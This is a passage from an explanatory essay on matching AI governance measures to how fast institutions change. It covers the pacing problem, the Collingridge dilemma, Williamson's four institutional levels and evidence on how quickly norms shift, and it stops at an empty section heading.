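# Matching AI governance measures to the speed of institutional change

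## Why does the speed of institutions matter for AI safety?

The speed of institutions matters for AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, because AI changes within months and a slow safeguard can arrive after the harm it was meant to prevent. AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use AI through laws, company policies, technical standards and professional custom, which take very different lengths of time to work. A company can change its release policy in a week, while a parliament may need years to pass a law and a regulator more years to enforce it. A profession's sense of what counts as careless can take even longer to change. The economist Oliver Williamson sorted institutions into four levels by how fast they change, with custom at the slow end and prices at the fast end.

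### Institutions, norms, rules and measures

An institution is a lasting rule or practice, written or unwritten, that shapes how people behave. Examples include the weekend and, in AI, the practice among leading developers of publishing safety test results alongside a new model. In everyday English, the word also refers to bodies such as courts and universities. As Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens saw institutions as the rules and resources through which people make and remake their social practices, and as the most enduring features of modern social life. A practice stable enough to guide people is also hard to change.

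A norm is an unwritten rule that people follow because others follow it and expect them to. For example, people queue at bus stops though no law requires it. Many security researchers who find a way around a chatbot's safeguards warn the developer before publishing it, and would think less of a colleague who didn't.

A formal rule is a written rule backed by an authority, such as a constitution, a statute or a regulation. Speed limits are formal rules, and so are the bans in the European Union's AI Act. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) lists scraping facial images to build recognition databases among the practices the Act forbids outright.

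An AI governance measure is any deliberate step by a company, government or profession to make building or using AI safer. For example, a developer might pay outsiders to attack its model before release. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines the field just as broadly, to include "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions". A measure happens on a particular date and becomes an institution only if it lasts.

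### Lead time and durability

The lead time of a measure runs from the first serious push for it until it changes behaviour. The first stage is getting the measure adopted. If it is a law, the second stage is usually a wait until it takes legal force. In the last stage, the people it binds have to change what they do, which may require new staff, new tests and a regulator able to check. Voluntary promises and norms skip the second stage because they never take legal force. Durability is how long a measure lasts before people repeal it, weaken it or start to ignore it.

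A law can pass long before it changes what AI developers do. Suppose a chatbot helps a fraudster empty several thousand pension accounts. Four months later, parliament passes a law that requires independent testing of every frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given date) before release. The law takes effect 18 months after that, to give companies time to prepare. The new regulator then spends two years hiring engineers and writing a test procedure before any developer changes how it releases a model. The lead time is 46 months, of which adoption took four.

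Meanwhile, two weeks after the scandal, the country's largest developer promises to let outsiders test its models, and it does so for its next release. In the eleventh month a rival releases a better model, and the developer drops the promise. Nobody outside the companies tests any models for the next 35 months, although anyone counting announcements would have recorded two successes by the end of month four.

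Real measures also fall behind schedule. In 1990 California adopted a zero-emission vehicle mandate that was to start with model year 1998 and be reviewed every two years. The reviews led to many delays and revisions, as Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) report in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They also let the state adjust to new expectations about what carmakers could build, but created uncertainty and led to some strategic behaviour.

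Durability isn't always good either. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly refused, and Congress did not update the statute until 1996, although experts had known for most of that time that its scientific premise was wrong.

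### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The phrase appears to come from Arizona State University, where an ethics centre directed by Peter French funded what he called "The Pacing Project". Marchant, Allenby and Herkert ran the project, and their 2011 book is subtitled *The Pacing Problem*. As early as 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn coined "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and culture's adjustment to it. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, prefers the writer Larry Downes's wording, "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change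 incrementally", though Downes largely welcomed the gap, unlike most people who write about it.

In a chapter of the 2011 book, Marchant gives two reasons for the gap. One is that many laws assume conditions won't change. In 1990 Congress set escalating penalties for US states with too much ozone in their air, and tied them to the limit then in use, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it, so the penalty scheme no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed.

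The other reason is that lawmaking has slowed. US agencies have to support each new regulation with more analysis than they once did, and they draft it expecting a lawsuit. Administrative lawyers call this ossification. Courts are slow partly by design, since they follow precedent to keep the law predictable. When a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's alleged anticompetitive conduct, the conduct was six years old, which the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

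Marchant's evidence is enough to show that serious lags happen, but not how common they are. His figures are mostly about technology, such as a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of DNA sequencing over a decade. For the law, he relies on individual cases and expert testimony, and he grants that scholars still dispute the extent and causes of ossification.

Currie and colleagues use ChatGPT as their AI example. It spread through education, law and healthcare within months of its release in late 2022. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and EU negotiators hurried to add rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, to the unfinished AI Act. AI is also hard to fit into fixed legal categories, because a system's risk depends on its use. For example, a fairly harmless customer-service chatbot becomes riskier when people start asking it for mental health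 advice.

But Italy was able to move fast because a general privacy law was already in force. Dickinson (2026) raises a similar objection in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that the law does not need to chase technology because existing law on fraud, negligence, contract and defamation already covers most of what people do with new tools. Broad standards such as "reasonable care" let judges settle the details once the facts are known, while narrow statutes become outdated. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law of the 1980s, forbids people to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. By the time most office workers had computers, that phrase could plausibly cover an employee who broke company policy by checking social media at work. The Supreme Court did not rule out such readings until 2021, in a 6–3 decision. Dickinson treats the slowness of lawmaking as a reason to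 legislate less.

The reply is that general law mostly acts after someone has suffered harm and gone to court, and the Microsoft case shows how long that can take. General wording also becomes outdated. Congress tried to keep the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but, as Dickinson notes, home video recorders and then streaming produced disputes that nobody had foreseen. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) concluded that neutral drafting may handle current technologies well but fails as technology changes, so the remedy has to lie in the wider legal system rather than in the wording of statutes. Dickinson's case looks strong for familiar wrongs such as fraud and defamation, but it is much weaker for harms so large or permanent that no court could compensate the victims.

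### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could redirect it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harms are plain, companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so controlling it has become slow and expensive. For example, scientists traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recounts, and by then the city depended on cars.

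The dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although Thierer regards it as more or less the same problem with a call for early control built in. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1900 it still would not have known how to regulate exhaust fumes. Faster institutions therefore help with the late half of the dilemma but do little for the early half, when lawmakers know too little.

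Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless, and much of his other work is advice on making decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with that work. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring options with low fixed costs, and continuing to look for mistakes after a technology has spread. He also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long construction times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He was not writing about AI, but at least the last three apply to the data centres behind frontier models.

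*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes cases in which societies have controlled technological risk, which the dilemma, taken literally, implies they cannot do. Air pollution rules came late but worked. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers could not predict every path to an accident, so they built in layers of backup. They could do this because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

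The same article argues that these successes depended on favourable conditions. Either experts already understood how the harm came about, as with most pollutants, or the dangerous activity was concentrated in a few places where somebody could impose strict controls. The hard cases include technologies, such as artificial intelligence, that are diffuse and poorly defined and whose risks depend heavily on how people use them. The article also counts letting control lag and then catch up as a success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. Much of the disagreement over early AI regulation is between people who expect AI's harms to be reversible, like smog, and so are willing to wait and correct them, and people who expect some of the harms to be permanent.

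### The pace of AI in late 2026

In late 2026, frontier models are still becoming more capable from month to month. Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will become far more powerful. *Advanced AI Governance* lists their methods, which range from surveying experts to interpreting market interest rates. Researchers also still disagree about whether more computing power and data will be enough to get there. A law with the 46-month lead time of the invented example would not change behaviour until October 2030 if the push for it began in December 2026.

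## What are the four levels of institutions, and how fast does each change?

The four levels are customs, formal rules, contracts and organisations, and prices and quantities. In *The New Institutional Economics*, Williamson (2000) estimated that customs change over centuries or millennia, and that major changes in formal rules take decades or centuries. People reorganise their contracts and organisations every one to ten years, and prices and output adjust more or less continuously. These speeds are one economist's rough estimates, given without measurements, and he wrote in the same article that "we are still very ignorant about institutions". He used the levels to show that new institutional economics, the school his article surveys, worked mostly on the middle two.

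### From customs to prices

Level 1 holds customs, traditions, norms and religion. Williamson guessed that most of them arose without much planning, and he suggested several reasons why they last so long. Some, like conventions, are useful to the people who follow them. Others become symbols that believers defend, and many fit together with other institutions. The weekend, for example, fits with school timetables, wage agreements and days of worship, so a country that moved it would have to change all of those too. Most economists of Williamson's school take level 1 as given. He set no goal for this level, since people rarely choose a custom by weighing its costs and benefits. He admitted that neither he nor Douglass North, another leading member of the school, could explain why unwritten rules have such a lasting influence on economies.

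Level 2 consists of constitutions, laws and property rights, along with the legislatures, courts and agencies that make and apply them. Each generation inherits most of these rules but can redesign some of them. Williamson called designing them well "first-order economizing". To illustrate the pace of change, he cited the European Union, which had been "in progress" for fifty years by 2000 and was, in his view, still in its early stages.

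Level 3 consists of contracts and organisations. Courts are expensive, and no complex contract can cover everything that might go wrong. People who depend on each other therefore settle most disputes themselves, and they look for arrangements that make this easier, such as a long-term contract with its own dispute procedure or a merger into a single firm. The aim is to choose an arrangement that suits their dealings. People tend to reconsider the choice when a contract expires or equipment needs replacing, which is the basis for the estimate that this level changes over a year to a decade.

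Level 4 covers the prices and quantities studied in economics textbooks. For example, a bakery that sells out by noon can bake more the next day or charge more. The bakery gets these decisions right by adjusting until no small change in price or output would leave it better off.

Williamson calls level 3 "governance", by which he means the contracts and organisations through which people manage their dealings with one another. AI governance is much broader and includes measures at all four levels. In Williamson's terms, a contract between an AI developer and a cloud company is governance, while the EU's AI Act is part of the level 2 "institutional environment".

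### How the levels affect one another

In Williamson's diagram, a solid arrow runs down from each level to the next because the higher level limits what people can do at the lower one. Dashed arrows running back up represent feedback. Williamson thought that every level affects every other in the long run, but he wrote that he would "mainly neglect" the feedbacks.

In *New Institutional Economics*, the MIT economist Paul Joskow (2004) fills in some of what Williamson left out. He illustrates the downward constraint with societies that have always shared their resources, which can't expect American or European property law to work if they adopt it overnight. His examples of feedback start with everyday business. When traders who used to deal only with relatives begin to sign long contracts with strangers, they have a reason to demand courts that enforce contracts. When factories pollute the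 air, the people who breathe it press for a law. Joskow adds that poor results of any kind, such as poverty or insecurity, create pressure for change, though the change doesn't always make things better.

Both kinds of arrow apply to AI, though neither economist was writing about it. A country whose officials routinely take bribes would gain little from a strict testing law. In the other direction, if several developers let outsiders test their models for a few years, legislators would have a working practice to copy into a statute, and engineers might come to regard such testing as ordinary care. A company measure that looks temporary can therefore affect the slower levels. Williamson set this feedback aside, so his article doesn't help in judging how often that happens.

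### Rare windows for reform

Formal rules sometimes change much faster than Williamson's usual decades or centuries. He lists the kinds of shock that have made this possible:

- civil war, as in England's Glorious Revolution
- foreign occupation, as after the Second World War
- a perceived threat, as in Japan's Meiji Revolution
- the breakdown of a system, as in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union
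- a military coup, as in Chile
- a financial crisis, as in New Zealand

These events open "rare windows of opportunity" for broad reform. Williamson warned that the response often fails, at least partly because people understand institutions poorly. He thought Russia's reformers, for example, had privatised too fast and with too little attention to what would come afterwards.

If the problem is poor understanding, a window brings a new rule sooner but does not make it better. Reformers who have drafted and tested their proposals beforehand should do better than those who start in the middle of the crisis, although Williamson does not test that idea. The windows he had in mind were also upheavals large enough to let a country rewrite whole systems of rules, and his list does not indicate how bad an AI accident would have to be before a parliament passed one statute.

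### Matching and remediableness

Williamson's best-known work, for which he shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, is about level 3. It explains why a firm makes some things itself and buys others. He argued that each transaction needs an arrangement that suits it, and he called this matching "discriminating alignment".

Transactions differ mainly in how often the parties deal with each other, how uncertain the future is, and how much value an investment would lose if one side walked away (Sent and Kroese, 2021, *Commemorating Oliver Williamson, a founding father of transaction cost economics*). A farmer who sells wheat can easily find another buyer, but a supplier who has built a machine that makes parts for a single car model depends heavily on the carmaker. The carmaker may depend just as heavily on the supplier.

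The arrangements run from simple to complex: a one-off purchase, a long contract with penalties and rules for disputes, a single firm that does both jobs, regulation and, as a last resort, a public agency. The complex ones give more protection but weaken incentives and add bureaucracy, so people should use them only where simpler ones would leave too much risk. Williamson thought that critics who condemned public agencies for having more rules and weaker incentives than firms missed the point. Those features are deliberate, and they suit some especially difficult transactions.

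The same reasoning applies to AI testing. A developer that wants to know whether its chatbot insults customers can hire any of several firms and switch if the work is poor. A one-off purchase is poorly suited to testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the testers need scarce expertise and access to trade secrets, and the developer has a motive to play down a bad result. A long contract that protects the testers' independence would work better, and so might a public agency.

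Matching is the best-tested part of Williamson's work, with more than 500 published studies by 2000. Joskow finds overwhelming support in them for the theory of when firms make rather than buy, but he faults most of them for measuring what makes buying costly while paying little attention to the costs of doing the work in-house. The studies also concern commercial decisions, so they are not evidence for the speeds of the four levels.

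Williamson's other tool for judging policies, the remediableness criterion, presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would bring a net gain after the costs of implementing it. He aimed it at economists who compared flawed markets with an imaginary government that knew everything and wanted only the public good.

Remediableness requires comparing voluntary AI testing with a regulator that a parliament could really create, not one that has 200 expert engineers on its first day. In the earlier invented example, the harm done during the 46-month wait counts against the regulator, but the voluntary promise lasted less than a year, which counts against voluntary testing. On those facts, the law may well be the better option, and a temporary measure to cover the wait would improve it further.

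The presumption in favour of existing arrangements is open to challenge. Hodgson (2014), in *On fuzzy frontiers and fragmented foundations*, recalls that Williamson thought worker cooperatives must be less efficient than ordinary firms because they are so rare. Hodgson replies that a society can get stuck with a poor arrangement because everything around it has adapted to it, and that cooperatives may do well or badly depending on the financial system they operate in. Williamson allowed critics to rebut the presumption, and he was right that leaving an established path has costs. But his reasoning relies on competition to weed out bad arrangements over time. Most AI safety practices are only a few years old, so their survival is little evidence of their quality.

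### One AI measure at four levels

The table applies Williamson's levels to the aim of having outsiders test every frontier model before its release. For each level, it shows a form that testing could take and the time Joskow gives for change in his version of the scheme. Williamson did not apply the levels to AI himself.

| Level | Time for change | Form of outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customs | 100 to 1,000 years | Engineers think it disgraceful to release a model that no outsider has tested |
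| 2. Formal rules | 10 to 100 years | A statute requires outside testing before release |
| 3. Contracts and organisations | 1 to 10 years | A developer gives a testing firm access to each new model under a three-year contract |
| 4. Prices and quantities | Day to day | The developer doubles the reward it pays outsiders for each serious flaw they find |

The developer can double the reward this afternoon, but only because it already runs a reward scheme, which is a level 3 arrangement. It can let the contract lapse after three years. The statute would bind its rivals as well. The custom would influence engineers even in countries without the statute, but no parliament or company can simply decide to create it. Joskow's figure for customs seems far too long for a young profession, since he was thinking of things like religion and language.

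A parliament can pass a statute in months, although statutes are formal rules and Williamson gave decades or centuries for change at that level. The difference arises partly because his figure is for "major changes in the rules of the game". A testing law would leave the constitution, the courts and property law unchanged, and parliament would pass it through an existing procedure.

That answer is a little too convenient, because Williamson never defined "major", so anyone could defend his estimate by calling every fast law minor. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the Nobel prize with him, divided rules into three groups that handle the case better. *Unbundling institutions* (Ménard and Martino, 2025) describes them as constitutional rules, which define the field in which people act; collective rules, which guide those working in a particular setting; and operational rules,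 which organise daily activity. An ordinary AI statute fits the collective group, so we need not expect it to change as slowly as a constitution.

Regulators are just as hard to place. Williamson puts the bureaucracy at level 2 but regulation and public agencies at level 3. An AI regulator's legal powers fit level 2, and its staffing and inspection contracts fit level 3. To estimate a measure's lead time, it is therefore more useful to ask which existing rules and organisations it has to change than which level it belongs to.

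### Stewart Brand's pace layers

The American writer Stewart Brand proposed a similar scheme for general readers in 1999. *Pace Layers Thinking* (Brand and Saffo, 2015) lists his six "pace layers", from fast to slow, as fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. "Governance" in Brand's scheme means roughly what government does, so it is closer to Williamson's level 2 than to his level 3. Brand adapted the idea from the architect Frank Duffy, who had divided commercial buildings into layers by how long they last. The shell might last 50 years, while people replace the services about every 15 years and sometimes move the furniture monthly.

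Brand focused on the feedback between layers that Williamson neglected. In an essay republished by the Long Now Foundation, he writes, "Fast learns, slow remembers." People try many things in fashion and commerce, and the few that prove their worth become part of governance and culture, which keep the fast layers from doing too much damage. He blames the disasters of the French and Russian revolutions on sudden changes in governance.

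He therefore sees little reason to worry that technology and business change quickly while government and culture change slowly: "That's their job." Nor does he see much reason to worry about runaway processes such as the Singularity, a hypothetical explosion in technological progress, because he thinks society can usually isolate and absorb the disruption. People who worry about the pacing problem draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difference in speeds.

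Brand offers little evidence for his optimism, and he once joked that the diagram was "a data free document". His own examples also count against his optimism. In the forests he takes as a model, a fire or disease occasionally upsets the whole system, and he mentions a three-hundred-year drought that wiped out an empire. Slow layers can absorb a shock only if they survive it, so Brand's reassurance holds only for reversible harms.

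### What institutional economists object to

Much of the criticism of Williamson's scheme is about its ranking of the levels by speed. Ménard and Martino keep the idea of layers but refuse to rank them this way, because customs sometimes change faster than formal rules. Sent and Kroese likewise report research in which some level 1 institutions change rapidly while others last as long as Williamson said. Joskow had already granted that the division into four is "somewhat arbitrary", though he found it useful for thinking about what a reform depends on. That defence seems fair, but if Joskow is right, the levels only show what might hold a measure back and shouldn't be used to estimate its lead time.

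Ménard and Martino also complain that the scheme leaves the interaction between levels as "a black hole". An arrow from law to business shows that the law matters, but not how it reaches businesses. They fill the gap with "meso-institutions", which translate general rules into specific ones, monitor whether people follow them, and enforce them. For example, the EU restricts pesticides, and national agencies then write the guidelines that farmers have to follow. In the invented example, the longest delay is the regulator's two years of preparation, which belong to this layer and would be missed by someone who looked only at the statute and the developers.

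Hodgson's criticism concerns the border between levels 2 and 3. Williamson stressed that firms mostly settle their disputes without going to court. Hodgson answers that, in developed capitalist countries, they do so because each side knows the other could sue. He borrows a comparison with peacetime armies, which are sometimes most effective when they have least to do. On this view, a developer's promise to let outsiders test its models will last longer where a court could enforce it or a regulator could step in. Williamson could reply that his solid arrows already show law constraining contracts. He also wrote that many policy questions need both levels, and cited a study of five countries in which the success of telephone privatisation depended partly on independent courts.

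The scheme's most serious omission for AI is that technology has no level of its own. Williamson conceded this, writing that economists still needed a way to study technical and organisational innovation together. Hodgson adds that Williamson's theory of contracts remains mostly static, so it is better at comparing arrangements than at explaining how one replaces another. The four levels therefore do not show how AI might change the speed of the institutions that govern it, for instance by helping a regulator write its test procedure in two months instead of two years.

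## Do norms really change more slowly than laws?

Norms don't always change more slowly than laws. The values people take from their upbringing do seem to change more slowly, often over several generations. But some norms have collapsed within about twenty years, including one that had lasted a thousand. Laws can also be slow to change, as with the Delaney Clause, which stayed in force for decades after experts knew that its premise was wrong. A norm is most likely to collapse quickly when people follow it only because everyone else does.

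### Roland's fast-moving and slow-moving institutions

The economist Gérard Roland argued in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004) that political institutions can change in sudden large steps, while culture, meaning social norms and the values beneath them, changes slowly and continuously. A legislature can replace an electoral system with one vote, and a revolution can replace a government almost overnight. Nobody has that kind of power over culture. A parliament can't vote to make people admire thrift, for example. Roland puts legal systems in between. One law can change in a day, but a whole legal system rarely does, and enforcement depends on whether people accept the law as legitimate.

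An institution is "fast-moving" if it can change quickly, even if it rarely does. A constitution can stand unchanged for a century and still count as fast-moving, because an assembly could replace it next year. Roland thinks concentrated power makes such changes rarer and larger. English kings had to share power with feudal lords, and England's political system changed gradually over the centuries, whereas the French monarchy became absolute and it took a revolution to change it.

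Roland compares culture and politics to an earthquake. Culture is like the pressure that builds slowly along a fault, and political institutions are like the landscape that changes suddenly when the fault slips. The comparison only works if culture keeps changing, since a culture that didn't change would never come into conflict with the rules.

Williamson also ranked custom among the slowest institutions to change, but he regarded sudden reform of formal rules as an exception. Roland saw sudden change as typical of political rules, and thought a slow drift in attitudes might cause it. A law that looks secure can therefore lose support for years before it suddenly changes.

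Roland's claim is hard to refute because he says only that norms change slowly "in general", and he names an exception himself, the tolerance of cigarettes.

### Attitudes after communism

The end of communism in Europe is a good test because formal rules changed there within a few years. In *The Long-Run Weight of Communism or the Weight of Long-Run History?*, Roland (2010) used the World Values Survey to compare the formerly communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe with the United States and the fifteen older members of the European Union. People in many countries answered the same survey questions in several waves between 1989 and 2005.

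In the formerly communist countries, support for state ownership rose and views of competition became more negative. People there were also more supportive than Westerners of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament or elections, and that support tended to grow. If new institutions quickly produced new values, they should have warmed to markets and democracy. When Roland combined the answers into two scales, the three groups of countries differed from each other much more than any group changed over the sixteen years.

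Roland calls this inertia, but growing support for state ownership is a change, though not the expected one. It may have been a reaction to the hardships of the 1990s. Western Europeans were more hostile to competition than people in the formerly communist countries. Still, the surveys are strong evidence against the idea that new laws soon bring matching values.

Roland suspects that much of the inheritance is older than communism. He relies on Pauline Grosjean's analysis of a 2006 survey of 21,000 households in 28 formerly communist countries and Turkey. Grosjean compared how much people in different places trusted others. Two places had more similar levels of trust if they had belonged to the same empire, such as the Ottoman or the Austro-Hungarian, for at least a century. The effect was as large as that of being 367 km closer together, when the average distance between places was 1,029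 km. A shared Soviet past made no significant difference. But empires did not acquire their territory at random, and some of these places may have been similar before an empire ruled them.

Germany is a cleaner case because the Allies divided it in 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans wanted from a government, so West Germans show roughly what East Germans might have thought without communism. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, ill or old. East Germans chose the state more often than West Germans, even after the economists allowed for income, education and occupation. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

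The gap had narrowed by the second survey. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept closing at the same pace. About a third of the convergence would come from older people dying and people born after reunification growing up, and the rest from individuals changing their minds. They also considered whether migration could explain the gap. About 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked a strong state may have been the most likely to leave. But if migration were the only cause, the gap should not have shrunk among the people who stayed.

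The forecast extended a straight line through two surveys taken five years apart, and it turned out to be wrong. When the same survey questions were repeated in 2017, the gap had not narrowed significantly since 2002 in four of the five areas. On average, individuals had stopped converging, and most of the narrowing that did occur came from younger people replacing older ones. At that pace, the gap over support for the sick would take almost another century to close. But the size of the gap depends on the question. In 2012, when Germans had to weigh redistribution against its costs, those in the east and west gave much the same answers.

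These studies measure private values, which are different from norms. A pensioner in Leipzig who thinks the state should pay for nursing care will probably go on thinking so whatever the neighbours say. A norm depends on what the neighbours do, so it can change much faster when their behaviour changes.

### The end of foot-binding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound the feet of girls from around the age of six, forcing the toes under the sole to produce a foot about four inches long. This was extremely painful and left women crippled and largely housebound. China's Manchu rulers tried to ban the practice in 1665 and again in 1847, but *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) reports that both bans failed. The practice later collapsed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and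 zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive generations of girls, since most women whose feet were already bound could not undo the damage.

Mackie, a political scientist, attributes both the long survival of footbinding and its sudden end to marriage. Parents bound their daughters' feet so that the girls could marry well. A family that stopped alone would have ruined its daughter's chances, even if every other family privately wanted to stop too. But once enough families had stopped, their daughters could marry one another's sons, and the reason for binding disappeared.

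The difficulty was getting enough families to stop together. In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons made it safe to leave daughters' feet unbound, because it guaranteed a supply of husbands. A Chinese society founded in 1897 and based in Shanghai eventually had 300,000 members. Reformers also explained the harm and pointed out that the rest of the world managed without the practice. In 1912 the new republic banned foot-binding, and this time the ban worked in many places.

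In Mackie's other example, a government did change a convention by decree. One Sunday morning in September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Drivers mainly cared about being on the same side as everyone else, so an order they expected everyone else to obey was enough. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Roland's point that nobody can decree a norm is therefore too broad. An authority can do it when people are not strongly attached to the old practice and expect everyone else to switch.

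Later research disputes Mackie's explanation and makes the decline look slower. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018) draws on interviews with almost 7,700 elderly women, mostly in the inland countryside. Of those born before 1943, 57% had had their feet bound for at least a short time. The practice declined there over about fifty years, from 1900 to 1950, and at different times in different counties. Girls who did handwork, especially for sale, were more likely to have bound feet, while knowing about a ban made no detectable difference. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, argue that families needed girls to sit and spin, and that foot-binding died out when factories made the handwork worthless.

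The interviews also found that women still believed bound feet led to a better marriage even as the practice was ending. This is awkward for Mackie's model, in which a change in that belief ends the practice. His model may fit the coastal areas and cities better, where foot-binding ended decades earlier and which the interviews mostly didn't cover. On either account, the custom disappeared within about fifty years of starting to decline, and much faster in some places, whereas Joskow's range for customs starts at a hundred years.

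Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had come up with the same pledge without knowing of his article, and that it was spreading to their neighbours. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another old case would be, because the prediction came first. But it comes from villages, where families know whom their children are likely to marry.

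### Same-sex marriage in the United States

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed quickly despite the subject's ties to religion. According to Gallup's *Same-Sex Marriage Support Inches Up to New High of 71%*, 27% of adults supported legal recognition in 1996, and support reached a majority in 2011. The Supreme Court extended recognition to the whole country in 2015, so majority opinion changed before national law did. About four in ten adults considered same-sex relations morally acceptable in 2001, and that share rose by nearly 30 percentage points over the next two decades (Fortune, 2026).

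Support for same-sex marriage had slipped to 65% by May 2026, six points below its peak in 2022 and 2023, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). The poll had about a thousand respondents, so a fall of that size is only a little more than chance could produce. But most of the fall came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 49% in 2023 (Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High*) to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats and independents hardly changed (Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*).

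These polls come from one country, and they measure opinions about what the law should be, not how fast people changed their behaviour towards gay couples. They do show that views tied to religion can change quickly. The recent fall is a reason to doubt that the change will last when one political party has only half accepted it.

### Tipping a norm in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a norm would still change with fewer reformers, which can't be tested for a historical case like foot-binding. The experiment took place online with 194 people in ten groups. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. People saw only their own partners' answers,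 yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

The confederates failed in all five groups where they made up less than 25% of the total. The largest of these minorities was 21%, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the others switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was the difference between failure and success.

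Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is lower if people remember fewer past rounds, and slightly higher if they are biased towards the old convention. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports other estimates ranging from 3.5% to 40%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that the threshold also depends on who interacts with whom. The confederates in Centola's experiment also never wavered, and winning that degree of commitment from a quarter of a profession would be most of a campaign's work.

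The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas reformers usually think that the existing norm is bad for people. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied harmful norms with 1,020 students in 54 groups. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue than green, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, students began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by switching. But anyone whose colour differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was larger when more of the group was choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

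Let *b* be what a person gains by choosing the colour they now prefer, and *p* the largest possible penalty for a mismatch. The share of the group that has to switch before the rest have an incentive to follow is:

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

The threshold is 43% of the group if the gain is 14% of the penalty, and falls to 30% if the gain is 40% of the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would fail to switch when the threshold was above about 35%, because too few people would be willing to go first. None of the six groups switched at 43%, and all six did at 30%. When groups could set the penalty themselves, their choices put the threshold at 40% on average, and only one group in six switched. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after they had a costly mismatch, and the higher penalties kept them in a norm that they would all have been better off without.

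With the threshold back at 43%, a poll of members' preferred colours was enough to get five of six groups to switch. Participants already knew roughly how preferences were shifting, so the poll probably helped by giving them confidence that others were ready to act.

Tying a norm to group identity can help it form faster but then make it very hard to change. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) describes a game played around the 2020 US presidential election in groups of only Republicans or only Democrats. Once a group had settled on a norm, the researchers changed the payments for some of its members so that switching paid better. When the two options were labelled with neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond those members. When the labels were pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, it did not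 spread, and the groups stayed in costly disagreement even though the payments were the same. The political labels had helped groups agree faster at the start.

### Smoking, seat belts and nuclear weapons

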